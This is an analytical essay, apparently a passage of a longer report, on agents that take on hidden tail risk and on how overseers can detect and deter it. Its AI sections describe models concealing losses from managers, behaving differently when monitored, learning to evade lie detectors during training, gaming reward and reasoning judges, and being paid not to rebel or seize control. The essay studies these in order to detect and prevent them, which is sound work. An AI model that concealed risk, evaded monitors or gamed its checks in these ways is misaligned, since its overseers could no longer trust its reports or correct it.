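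Theory gives some idea of what a capable model might do if it knew the odds. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their budget runs out and bear no losses beyond it. In one example, an AI assistant has built up 10 points of a user's goodwill and has one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 100.

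| | Moderate answer | Very detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for the user | 7 | 4.5 |
| Average result for the assistant, which can lose only 10 | 8 | 9 |

The moderate answer is better for the user, but an assistant that maximises its own score picks the detailed one because the user bears most of the rare loss. This is deliberate loading, and it follows from an ordinary instruction to maximise a score. If there are more rounds, the assistant also has future rewards to lose, which can make it more careful.

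An experimenter could give a language model a trading task with similar odds and vary whether the report to its manager would reveal the rare loss. If the model took the risk more often when the report would omit the loss, that would be much better evidence that it deliberately takes on hidden tail risk than an insider trade is.

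## How to detect each kind, and how to tell them apart

An experimenter can set the odds of a rare loss and decide who is told about it. Someone overseeing a real fund or trading system usually starts with only its returns, and detecting hidden tail risk from returns takes a very long time, whether or not the agent took the risk knowingly.

### Thirty-seven years of returns

The chance that the example fund crashes at least once in n quarters is 1 − 0.98^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing a crash, an overseer needs

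0.98^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148 quarters,

or 37 years. Few managers stay in charge of a fund that long, and the overseer would learn of the risk only when investors lost everything.

Watching many funds at once is quicker only if the funds crash independently. A group of 37 funds produces 148 quarterly returns in a year. But if the same fall in the market would ruin all 37, none of them is likely to crash in a year without one, and the overseer learns little more than from four quarters of a single fund.

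### Inspecting the strategy

An overseer who knows what a fund holds and how it trades can detect hidden tail risk before a crash. Foster and Young found that pay schemes can't separate skilled managers from imitators, but their finding doesn't apply when investors know the strategy.

A list of a fund's holdings may not reveal its tail risk. *Tail Risks across Investment Funds* (Lin, 2011) gives the example of merger arbitrage, in which a fund trades the shares of two companies and bets that their merger will go through. The fund can lose heavily if the merger collapses, so it has in effect sold a put option. An investor who reads the list sees only shares and greatly underestimates the danger.

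When a search procedure has produced the strategies, the overseer should inspect the top-ranked ones first, as Beale and his co-authors suggested. The top 70 of the 10,000 trading rules included all 67 loaded rules that survived, whereas 70 rules picked at random would include fewer than one loaded rule on average.

Stress scenarios also work whether or not the agent knew about the risk, but they catch only the dangers someone thought to include. Past crises provide some scenarios. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) reports that the hedge funds hit hardest in the 1998 crisis also did predictably worse than their peers in 2007–2008. Funds that lost value when tail risk was high earned over 6% a year more on average than funds hedged against it, as we would expect if investors were paying them to insure against disasters.

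This method works only if a milder version of the loss has already happened. Lo's put-selling fund lost nearly a third of its value in 1998, which is a clear warning. The example fund gives no such warning, and UBS's thin hedges covered exactly the small losses that might have provided one.

### A performance measure that is harder to game

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager couldn't raise without real information or skill. Their formula, as Rácz (2019) sets it out in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, is

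Θ = 1 / [(1 − ρ) × Δt] × ln{ (1/T) × Σ [(1 + r_t) / (1 + f_t)]^(1 − ρ) }.

Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, f_t is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each period in years, and ρ is how much the investor dislikes risk. A score of 3% means the fund is worth as much to that investor as a riskless asset paying 3 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate.

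The exponent makes large losses count heavily. With ρ = 3 and a safe rate of zero, a flat quarter adds 1 to the sum, a quarter that halves the fund adds 4, and a quarter that loses 90% adds 100. A larger sum means a lower score, and a total loss sends the score to minus infinity. A manager can raise the Sharpe ratio by switching to safe assets after a lucky start, but that alone doesn't improve this score, because each period enters the sum separately.

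Suppose a variant of the example fund still gains 3% in a normal quarter but loses half its value, rather than all of it, in the rare event. The honest fund below has the same average return and spread as the honest trading rules.

| | Average quarterly return | Quarterly Sharpe ratio | Θ, with ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fund | 1% | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| Variant, with the loss at its true odds | 1.9% | 0.26 | −0.7% |
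| Variant, with half the money in cash | 1.0% | 0.26 | 2.7% |
| Variant, on a record without the loss | 3% | no limit | 11.8% |

The first two funds have nearly equal Sharpe ratios, but the honest one scores clearly higher on the new measure. The fund in the third row, however, scores almost the same as the honest fund. Consistent with this, *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) finds that the measure's penalty for tail risk is mild when returns vary little or when ρ is low. The result also depends on the choice of ρ. Rácz uses values from 2 to 4, and with ρ = 2 the variant in the second row scores 3.4%, about the same as the honest fund.

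The last row is the bigger problem, because a "manipulation-proof" measure doesn't help an investor whose five-year record happens to contain no crash. The term means that a manager without special information can't gain on average by selling puts, since the records that include a crash score so badly.

A related figure, the doubt ratio, looks for records that are too smooth. Brown and others devised it in 2010, and Rácz gives it as roughly

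2 × average excess return / variance of excess returns + 1.

The honest fund has a ratio of about 14. A typical loaded rule that survived the twenty quarters has a ratio of about 600, so an overseer could suspect it before any crash. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those.

A manager who spreads reported losses over several months can also produce a high doubt ratio, so a high ratio isn't specific to tail risk. The test also misses strategies with bumpier returns. If the safe rate was about 5%, Lo's fund had a doubt ratio of only about 20 over its eight years, close to the honest fund's.

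### Private conduct

An overseer cannot use any of these methods to learn whether the agent knew about the risk. For people, one way to find out is to compare their choices at work with their personal choices, as economists did with mortgage bankers and their houses.

An AI system has no house to sell, so the nearest equivalent test is to prompt it, in a separate session, for advice to someone else with an identical position. If a trading model that uses the example fund's strategy responds with a warning that the strategy could lose everything, the model evidently has some representation of the loss.

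The warning doesn't show that this representation affected the model's own trades, which might come from a narrow habit. A contradiction between the two sessions doesn't prove deception either, because Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that calls the position safe as a trader and dangerous as an adviser may be sincere both times.

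### Internal records

E-mails and committee papers can show what people knew before anyone had a reason to defend them. The AI counterpart is a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it works. (Its written reasoning is another record, but often an incomplete one.)

A model's activations can reveal things that a behavioural test misses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model trained to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how training scored it. The model showed no misalignment on the main behavioural test, but an internal feature that the researchers called a "toxic persona" was more active than usual.

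Detectors that read activations can also be very accurate. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, cite earlier work in which such detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest ones. But if 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a detector that catches 95 of them also flags 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of the answers it flags are deceptive.

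A lie detector may also be the wrong tool, because an agent can hide tail risk without saying anything false. An overseer would need to know whether the model represents a crash when it chooses a trade. Building a detector for that requires examples where the answer is already known, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need even for strategic deception.

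Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something, because careful people keep awkward subjects out of e-mails and a detector can miss a representation that is there.

### Telling the agent about the loss

An agent that didn't know about a loss may change course when told about it, but one that already knew has no new reason to. Suppose a manager believes that the example fund has a 0.2% chance of ruin each quarter. He expects it to earn 2.8% a quarter, compared with 1% from the safe strategy. If he learns that the true chance of ruin is 2%, his estimate falls to 0.94%, and he should switch to the safe strategy if he wants the best average return for his investors.

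The equivalent test for a search procedure is to add the crash to the data at its true odds and rerun the search. The script with 10,000 rules then drops the ones with hidden tail risk. With a language model, an experimenter can state the odds in the instructions and see whether the model's trades change.

A manager who already knew about the risk can pass this test by acting surprised and selling, and he has good reason to do so once he knows that the overseer knows. The overseer can partly avoid this by passing on the information without revealing its source, for example in an ordinary research note sent to every desk.

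An agent that keeps its position after an anonymous warning is harder to interpret than one that sells. A manager who is paid a share of the profits from every good quarter may not have known about the risk, but decide to keep the position once he understands it. Only then does he start taking the tail risk deliberately. Someone in denial may dismiss the warning, as the UBS desk disregarded its own analysis of the market. A system that has learned to treat holding bonds as a goal would keep them too. So an agent that sells after the warning probably hadn't understood the risk, but we can't conclude that one that keeps its position had known about it.

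### Watching for evasion

If an agent is concealing risk, its exposure should also move to places the monitor doesn't check, and its behaviour should change when it thinks someone is watching.

Fund managers seem to behave differently around reporting dates. CFA Institute (2012) summarises research that found suspicious returns in the last minutes of the last trading day of the quarter. The evidence of manipulation was stronger for funds with more to gain from a better ranking. Another study found that the funds with the most to gain or lose from their results, and the most opportunity to inflate them, reported unusually high returns in December. These studies are about inflated returns rather than tail risk, but an overseer could similarly check whether option positions shrink just before each reporting date.

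The two traces can also appear when no one is trying to hide the risk. UBS's lower limit on exposure to Japan led the bank to put spare cash into a tail risk it wasn't measuring, but there is no sign that the staff wanted to avoid monitoring.

An experimenter can change the signs that an AI system is being monitored and keep everything else the same. For example, the experimenter could tell a trading system that the risk department has stopped reading its option positions, and see whether it sells more puts. Smith and colleagues suggest this kind of test for the dog that whines at the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

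If it does, the cause could still be a habit. Other researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone strategically or just reacting to the phrase. A trading system might have learned to avoid options whenever its instructions contain the words "risk department". A better test would use signs of monitoring that weren't in its training, because a system that plans could work out what they meant, while one acting from habit probably wouldn't respond.

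Investigators can also fool themselves by searching too hard. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from Redwood Research, warns that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned. Someone who tries 10,000 prompts and publishes the one that made a model hide a loss has selected that result much as the script selected its trading rule.

### How repeated screening imitates evasion

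The clearest case of mindless evasion comes from programs that were unaware of being tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. To stop them from getting faster at copying, Ofria paused the system whenever a mutation occurred, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

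Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test.

Ofria changed the inputs to match those in the normal environment, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism, while it was running, that would have outpaced its ancestors.

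The organisms met two criteria for strategic concealment, because they behaved differently when observed and adapted after Ofria repaired the check. But they had no representation of Ofria or of what he wanted. Mutation produced variants, and his test removed the ones it could detect.

The same thing can happen when a firm screens trading strategies. Suppose the script's top 67 rules are all loaded, and the risk department's check catches 90% of loaded rules. The firm submits the rules one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and discards each one that fails until one passes. About seven of the 67 can pass, so the firm will discard about eight rules on average before it finds one. That rule is loaded too, but its risk is in a place the check doesn't cover.

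Nobody designed this rule to beat the check, and the same was true of the disguised rule that got past the risk department earlier. No rule changed at any point, and the firm may have rejected each of the other rules in good faith.

The problem gets worse if the firm builds its next batch by making small changes to the winner. Suppose a check caught 90 of 100 loaded rules in the first batch, and 95% of the loaded rules in the second batch inherit whatever let their parent pass. The check then catches about 5 of 100 in the second batch.

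The check fails here because the firm always takes the highest scorer, and the loaded rules score highest. If the firm instead applied the check to all 10,000 rules and picked one at random from those that passed, the chance of getting a loaded rule would be about 0.1%.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a more optimistic argument about discarding failures. Suppose 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers pick ideas at random and discard every system that fails, the odds that a system which passes is aligned are

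(10% × 90%) : (90% × 10%) = 1 : 1,

so the chance rises from 10% to 50%. If they instead train the AI to pass the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

The calculation is right if systems are picked at random. But when developers also choose the system with the best results, and a hidden fault improves those results, far fewer than 10% of the systems they test may be sound. In the post's own example, if only 1% of systems are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the chance that a system is aligned to just 2%.

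Cundy and Gleave tested how language models are affected when a lie detector is used in their training. Their scoring gave 2 points for a deceptive answer that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer, and −1 for a deceptive answer that it caught. If the detector caught a random share q of lies, a lie would score 2 − 3q on average, so the truth would score higher once q exceeded a third. But a real detector tends to miss the same kinds of lies, and a model that tries many answers can find them.

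When the training method let the model explore its own answers, the model sometimes learned to evade the detector, and over 85% of its answers were then deceptive. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept it close enough to an honest starting version. When the model learned only from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Evasion therefore depended partly on how much the training method let the model explore. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted the facts the model had received, so an answer could count as deceptive without any intent to deceive.

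Developers face this problem whenever they find a failure, train it away and test again. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that this cycle can fit a model to the tests that found its failures, and might teach it to hide misalignment. The paper proposes instead to predict failures from the training data before training starts. For a trading system, the simplest version would be to check whether the data contain a crash.

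### Separating adaptation from selection

An overseer can do better by keeping one check out of the selection process. Suppose 20 loaded systems have passed the firm's usual check, and the held-out check catches 90% of loaded strategies. If blind selection got the systems past the usual check, about two should pass the held-out one. If 15 pass, luck is not a plausible explanation, and either the systems anticipate what a check will look for or the held-out check misses the same strategies as the usual one.

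The overseer can't keep reusing the reserved check this way, because once the firm discards the systems that fail it and searches again, the check becomes part of the selection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on discarding failures, likewise argues that developers should use some measures in training and hold others in reserve.

Timing also helps distinguish planning from selection. If a system reads about a new check in the morning and moves its exposure that afternoon, although nobody has retrained or replaced it, selection among versions can't have happened in between. Earlier training could still have taught the system to react to such announcements, but if the check is of an unfamiliar kind and the system evades it precisely, planning becomes the better explanation. The firm should also record how many candidates it rejected. If one strategy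 with hidden tail risk passes after eight rejections, that is weak evidence of intent, because blind selection would produce the same result.

The table shows what each test would most likely find.

| Test | Unwitting | Reckless | Knowing but open | Knowing and concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect positions, run stress scenarios | Finds the exposure if the test covers it | The same | The same, with the agent's help | May miss a disguised exposure |
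| Compare private and official conduct | No precautions in either | Perhaps vague precautions | Private caution matches what it tells others | Protects itself while reassuring others |
| Read internal records | No sign of the loss | Suspicions, but no proper study | The loss, which the agent also discloses | The loss, which the agent leaves out of reports |
| Tell the agent about the loss | Often changes, if it serves the principal | May dispute or avoid the news | Little reason to change | Keeps the exposure, or feigns surprise |
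| Tighten a check | No response, but repeated screening can imitate evasion | Usually no response | Reports the exposure or asks for an exemption | Moves the exposure elsewhere |
| Vary whether anyone is watching | No difference, unless selection or training produced one | Usually no difference | No difference | Less exposure when watched |

An overseer who only has to decide whether to allow a strategy can skip most of these tests. The example fund is equally dangerous whatever its manager knows. Harm that comes from the way a market works can also be just as serious whatever the participants know. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that simple learning algorithms can sustain high rates of cooperation without any intent to collude. It also shows that designers can write market rules that are robust to such algorithms without having to prove that anyone agreed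 to fix prices.

Intent matters much more when the overseer depends on the agent for information. If a desk took on a tail risk unwittingly, the bank can use the desk's own records to look for similar positions. If the desk hid the risk, the bank has to check those records independently, including the ones that list no risky positions.

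## Which remedies work on which kind of agent

An overseer who has found a hidden tail risk must decide how to stop the agent from taking it again. With people, the usual remedy is to change how the bank pays them. Suppose a trader at a bank uses the example fund's strategy. The bank holds back his bonus for four years and cancels it if the crash comes first. The chance that the bonus survives is

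0.98^16 ≈ 72%.

Ignoring interest, delaying the bonus cuts its expected value by 28% for a trader who knows the odds of a crash. A trader who has never thought about a crash expects the full amount, so the delay gives him no reason to trade differently. A trader in denial, who puts the chance of a crash at 0.2% a quarter, expects to lose only 3%.

### How much deferral would stop a deliberate trader?

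Losing 28% may not change a deliberate trader's mind. Suppose he manages $100 million, the bank takes out the profit each quarter, and his bonus is 20% of that profit. A normal quarter earns him $600,000 on the risky strategy, compared with $200,000 on the safe strategy that always gains 1%. After four good years on the risky strategy, he has 16 bonuses waiting, worth $9.6 million. Another risky quarter is then worth

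98% × $600,000 − 2% × $9.6 million = $396,000,

which is still almost twice what he would get by playing safe. He should switch only when he has about $19.4 million waiting, which takes eight years of bonuses. The calculation leaves out the job he would lose in a crash, which might persuade him to switch sooner.

Waiting would deter him even less if the bonus grew along with the fake returns, as in Foster and Young's example.

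### The rules on bankers' pay

Until October 2025, Britain's most senior bankers had to wait about eight years for the last of their bonus. Regulators then cut the wait to four years, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). Senior bankers can now receive a first instalment after one year instead of three. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, whereas they previously had to defer 60% of the whole of a large bonus. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the changes became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

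Banks defer only part of a bonus and pay it in instalments, so a deliberate trader loses much less than 28%. The table is based on a £1 million bonus, equal yearly instalments and the example fund's odds.

| Minimum for a highly paid senior manager | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Instalments | Years 3 to 7 | Years 1 to 4 |
| Average amount lost to a crash | £197,000 | £84,000 |

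The expected loss falls from about 20% of the bonus to about 8%.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defended the shorter wait with data in *PS21/25* (2025). It reported that 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking surfaced within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. These figures cover bad outcomes of every kind, and hidden tail risk takes longer than most to surface. The example fund has only a 28% chance of crashing within four years. The data also exclude problems nobody has discovered yet, so they probably overstate how quickly problems surface.

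The regulators accept that more losses may now appear after a bonus has been paid. They point out that banks can freeze a bonus during an investigation and can cut a person's other unpaid bonuses for an old mistake. They also hope that shorter deferral will reverse a shift towards higher salaries, which a bank can't easily reduce after a loss. That is a good argument about absorbing losses, but a weaker one about stopping traders from deliberately taking on tail risk, because a trader on a fixed salary gains little from that risk.

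European Union law requires banks to defer at least 40% of a bonus, or 60% of a particularly large one, for four to five years. It also caps bonuses at the level of salary, or twice that if shareholders agree. Britain removed its cap in 2023. The United States has no general deferral rule for bankers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to restrict pay that encourages inappropriate risks, but they proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 and finalized none of them. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that depended on accounts the company later had to correct. This rule would not affect the manager of the example fund, because the fund's accounts are accurate in every quarter.

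There is little direct evidence that deferral or clawback reduces hidden tail risk. Deferred shares for senior staff did not restrain the UBS desk, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no benefit in the crisis from tying chief executives' interests to shareholders'. Neither finding isolates the effect of deferral, because shares also reward an executive when a gamble succeeds. Regulators won't learn much from the 2025 changes soon, because losses like the example fund's take more than a decade on average to arrive.

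### Can pay reach someone who doesn't know?

Deferred pay that is too weak to stop a deliberate trader also gives an unwitting one no selfish reason to investigate his tail risk. Learning about the risk would benefit him only if it might change what he does, and in the example even a trader who knows the odds carries on with $9.6 million in deferred pay at stake. An unwitting trader might still investigate for his investors' sake.

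Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment with loan officers at Indian banks, reported in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015). Strong rewards for profitable lending made the officers screen applications more carefully, but postponing the payment weakened this effect. The losses were ordinary defaults, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rare disasters, but it suggests that deferring pay can reduce the motive to investigate as well as the motive to gamble.

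If a bank takes back bonuses only from people who knew about a risk, a trader who suspects one has a reason not to investigate it or put it in writing, and someone who would otherwise have disclosed it has a reason to keep quiet. The bank can avoid both problems by cancelling bonuses after any crash, although it will then punish some people who were careful but unlucky.

A longer wait also lets the bank see more crashes before it rewards and promotes people. Of the traders who use the example fund's strategy, 92% survive one year, 72% survive four and 45% survive ten. Waiting longer removes deliberate and unwitting traders at the same rate.

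Deferring pay also affects who takes the job. A trader who knowingly hides tail risk values a dollar deferred for four years at 72 cents, while a sincere optimist values it at a full dollar and will work for less. A bank that lengthens the deferral may end up with fewer traders who hide the risk and more who can't see it.

### Penalties for a machine

An AI trading system receives no bonus that could be deferred. In his VoxEU column *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, Danielsson argues that the usual regulatory rewards and penalties don't work on AI because "It does not care about bonuses or punishment." His 2025 article with Andreas Uthemann for the Systemic Risk Centre adds that reputational damage doesn't matter to an algorithm either. Supervisors can still put pressure on the bank, but the bank must then find a way to control its AI.

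One way to penalise an AI is to build the penalty into its training. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) asked how a firm could make its AI take account of harm to others, such as a panic that triggers a profitable bailout. Byrd's trading agent gives a partial answer, since it nearly stopped spoofing when suspicious behaviour reduced its reward. The agent didn't need to care about punishment, because training changed its policy directly. Danielsson's claim is right about ordinary bonuses and fines, but too strong if it means that no penalty can change what an AI does.

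Training can teach a policy only about losses that occur in its data or simulations. Suppose a simulated market ruins the example fund with probability q each quarter, and the designer multiplies the loss by a penalty factor λ. The fund's average reward is

(1 − q) × 3% − q × λ × 100%,

and the safe strategy's is 1%. At the true odds of 2%, the fund scores 0.94% with no extra penalty (λ = 1), so training slightly favours the safe strategy. If the simulation includes the crash only half as often, the fund scores 1.97% and wins. Doubling the penalty brings it down to 0.97%, so a harsher penalty can make up for a crash that is too rare in training. If q is zero, however, the fund scores 3% whatever the penalty.

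Fixing the penalty after each failure may not be enough either. Danielsson and Uthemann describe Eurisko, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. After each of its three victories, the organisers changed the rules to deal with a trick they had already seen, but they stopped Eurisko only by telling its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and his AI were not welcome.

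### A reward with four parts

Penalising visible losses can make hidden ones more attractive. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, propose a reward that combines four measures:

reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio.

An investor uses the weights w₁ to w₄ to set how much each part matters. Downside deviation measures only the size of losses. Differential return is the average return above a benchmark, divided by beta, which is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The Treynor ratio is the annual return above the risk-free rate, also divided by beta.

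This comparison uses only the first two parts, measured quarterly and weighted equally. One of the honest trading rules described earlier has a downside deviation of about 2.3%, while the example fund's is zero on a record without a crash.

| | Return only | Return minus downside, no crash in the data | Return minus downside, crash at its true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 1.0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
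| Example fund | 3.0 | 3.0 | −13.2 |

The penalty increases the fund's lead from 2 points to 4.3 when the data contain no crash, but puts the fund far behind when the data include the crash.

The other two parts have a similar weakness. The example fund's returns don't vary before the crash, so its beta is zero and neither ratio has an upper limit. Srivastava and his co-authors show that their reward is bounded, but they assume beta is safely above zero, typically at least 0.3. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary shares, but not for a strategy that looks unrelated to the market until it collapses.

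Their tests covered only a few shares. On Nvidia, the agent's largest fall from a peak was 8%, compared with up to 15% for competing strategies, and its peak profit was slightly higher than theirs. It also lost less than Netflix shares did in the 2022 downturn. The reward measures visible losses like these. The reported comparisons are with other strategies rather than with the same agent trained on a simpler reward, so it is unclear how much the four-part formula contributed. Srivastava and colleagues leave measures of tail risk to future work.

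### Checking the reasons for a trade

A trainer can also reward an AI for good reasons as well as good results. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to pick shares from daily news. A second model judged whether the news supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning led to the choice of shares, and whether the news supported that choice. The average of the three scores, s, ranged from 0 to 1.

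Multiplying the profit or loss by this score lets a model that expects to lose money shrink its penalty by reasoning badly, since a 4% loss multiplied by a score of zero is zero. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the model's average score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. They call this behavior "penalty evasion".

Their solution multiplies a gain by 0.5 + s and a loss by 2 − s. A 4% gain then counts as 6 with perfect reasoning (s = 1) and 2 with the worst (s = 0). A 4% loss counts as −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with the worst, so bad reasoning no longer helps. With this reward, the score on losing choices was 0.966.

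They trained the model on Chinese shares and tested it on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025.

| | Before training | Rewarded for returns only | Rewarded for returns and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Chinese shares | 32.6% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Reasoning score | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Hallucination rate | 1.9% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 9.8% | 10.9% | 12.0% |
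| Return, American shares | 16.9% | 12.6% | 15.3% |

Training with a reward based only on returns badly damaged the model's reasoning, but adding the check made it better than it was before training. But the check didn't reduce the largest fall on Chinese shares, and on American shares the original model earned more than either trained version. The test lasted four months, during which the main Chinese index rose 18%, so it included no crash.

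The judge compares the model's reasoning with the news the model received, so a careful argument for selling crash insurance could still score well if the news doesn't mention a crash. A judge designed to look for ways the trade could lose everything might do better, but Sun and colleagues didn't test one. They also stopped training early because they lacked computing power, and they acknowledge that the model might learn to fool the judge in a longer run. A system that knowingly conceals a risk could learn to write reasons that look better for the same trade.

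### Paying an AI that has aims of its own

These training penalties assume that training can shape what a system does. Developers could instead try to bargain with a system that ends up with aims they never intended. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs, letting them spend the money largely as they like, and training them to be cautious about their own resources. Such an AI would rather have $40 for certain than a 50% chance of $100.

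The proposal describes this caution with the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. The value can never exceed 1, so a fortune is hardly better than a few hundred dollars. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promised. It will cooperate if

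51% × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 50%,

which means a payment x of about $394. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued each extra dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

Forethought is concerned with rebellion, but the same preferences could also discourage an AI from deliberately taking on hidden tail risk. Suppose an AI can choose the example fund's strategy, which earns it $3,000 in a normal quarter and nothing after a crash, or the safe strategy, which earns it $1,000 for certain. An AI that wants the highest average payment picks the risky strategy, which pays $2,940 on average. The cautious AI values the risky strategy at 0.98 and the safe one at almost exactly 1, so it chooses the safe strategy. It would not have this reason to do so if it kept its pay after a crash.

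An AI that doesn't know about the crash might do the opposite. It would see perfectly steady pay from the risky strategy and fluctuating pay from an honest one. Caution about its own resources would then push it towards hidden tail risk, much as the Sharpe ratio pushes a search procedure.

Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed, and that too much caution would lead an AI to steal a small sum it was sure to get. Critics add that an AI might only pretend to be cautious during training, or wait to rebel until its chances were better, and that an outsider who made a more believable offer could buy its cooperation.

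The most relevant objection to paying AIs is that people can pay only for work whose quality they can judge, so an investor who can't see tail risk can't pay an AI for avoiding it. Supporters suggest paying a bonus later, once people can check the work. This is deferred pay again, but it would probably work better on an agent that cares much more about losing its pay than about increasing it.

### Limits and capital requirements

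Some remedies work regardless of what the agent knows or wants. If a bank has $1 billion of capital and limits the example fund's strategy to $50 million, a crash costs the bank 5% of its capital whether the trader is a cynic, an optimist or a computer program. As the UBS desk showed, the limit has to apply to the position's face value rather than its measured risk.

A capital requirement also makes a position more expensive to hold, because shareholders' money costs more than borrowing. The super-senior tranche in the earlier example earns $2 million a year on each $1 billion after the cost of the loan and the hedge. Suppose shareholders want a return 10 percentage points a year higher than lenders do.

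| Capital required | Shareholders' money per $1 billion | Extra cost per year | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, the American rate for AAA securities | $16 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 4%, the rate for ordinary mortgages | $40 million | $4 million | −$2 million |

At the higher rate, the trade is no longer profitable, so a desk that sincerely believes the tranche is safe has no reason to buy it. The capital itself would have absorbed only a small part of UBS's loss.

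A charge on exposure can also help with training. If the designer subtracts 2.1 percentage points from the reward for every quarter that a policy holds the example fund's position, the fund scores 0.9%, which is less than the safe strategy. The policy can learn this from calm quarters alone, because the charge applies whether or not a crash occurs. But the designer can only charge for exposure they recognise. A policy may find a position that the rule doesn't cover, just as repeated screening can produce one that passes a check. An agent that hides risk on purpose will look for such a position.

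### Making the operator pay

The law can also make the firm that uses an AI system pay for the harm it causes. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intent, people could escape it by delegating decisions to programs that have none. They recommend judging AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies that design and use them responsible. In finance, Hall likewise wants the trading manager to be held responsible for the system.

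Under a negligence rule, the operator of the example fund would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing for a crash. Under strict liability, it would pay however careful it had been. Strict liability gives an operator the strongest reason to look for risks it doesn't know about, because not knowing about a risk wouldn't excuse it from paying.

Liability works only if the operator can afford to pay. Suppose it earns $600,000 in each normal quarter from a $100 million fund that has a 2% chance each quarter of losing everything. If the operator is liable for the full loss, the crash costs it an average of $2 million a quarter, so it should close the fund. If it has only $10 million to lose, the average cost falls to $200,000 and it makes money by carrying on. The law could require it to hold more capital or buy insurance, although an insurer can miss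 the same risk, as AIG did.

The Systemic Risk Centre article warns that investigators may be unable to tell whether the bank, the vendor, an executive or the developers caused an AI's bad decision. Penalties could then fall on the wrong people, or encourage firms to keep their systems obscure. Strict liability for the firm that deploys the system avoids part of this problem, because investors would know whom to sue and the firm could settle with its vendor by contract.

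Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, argues that American financial regulators already have broad powers over AI but lack the expertise to use them well. He suggests letting them test firms' systems with invented data. This could expose an unwitting system that has no crash in its data, but a system that can detect the test might behave well only while it lasts. Magnuson also expects self-regulation to work better than enforcement because insiders understand their own systems best, but insiders at UBS missed the risk too.

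In the table, "harm" marks a remedy that can make matters worse if the overseer uses it on that kind of agent.

| Remedy | Unwitting | Reckless | Knowing but open | Knowing and concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay, lost after any crash | No direct effect; harm: may attract more optimists | A reason to look, if enough is at stake | Deters if enough is at stake | Deters if enough is at stake |
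| Clawback only from those who knew | No effect | Harm: a reason not to look | Harm: a reason to stop disclosing | May deter; harm: more reason to hide |
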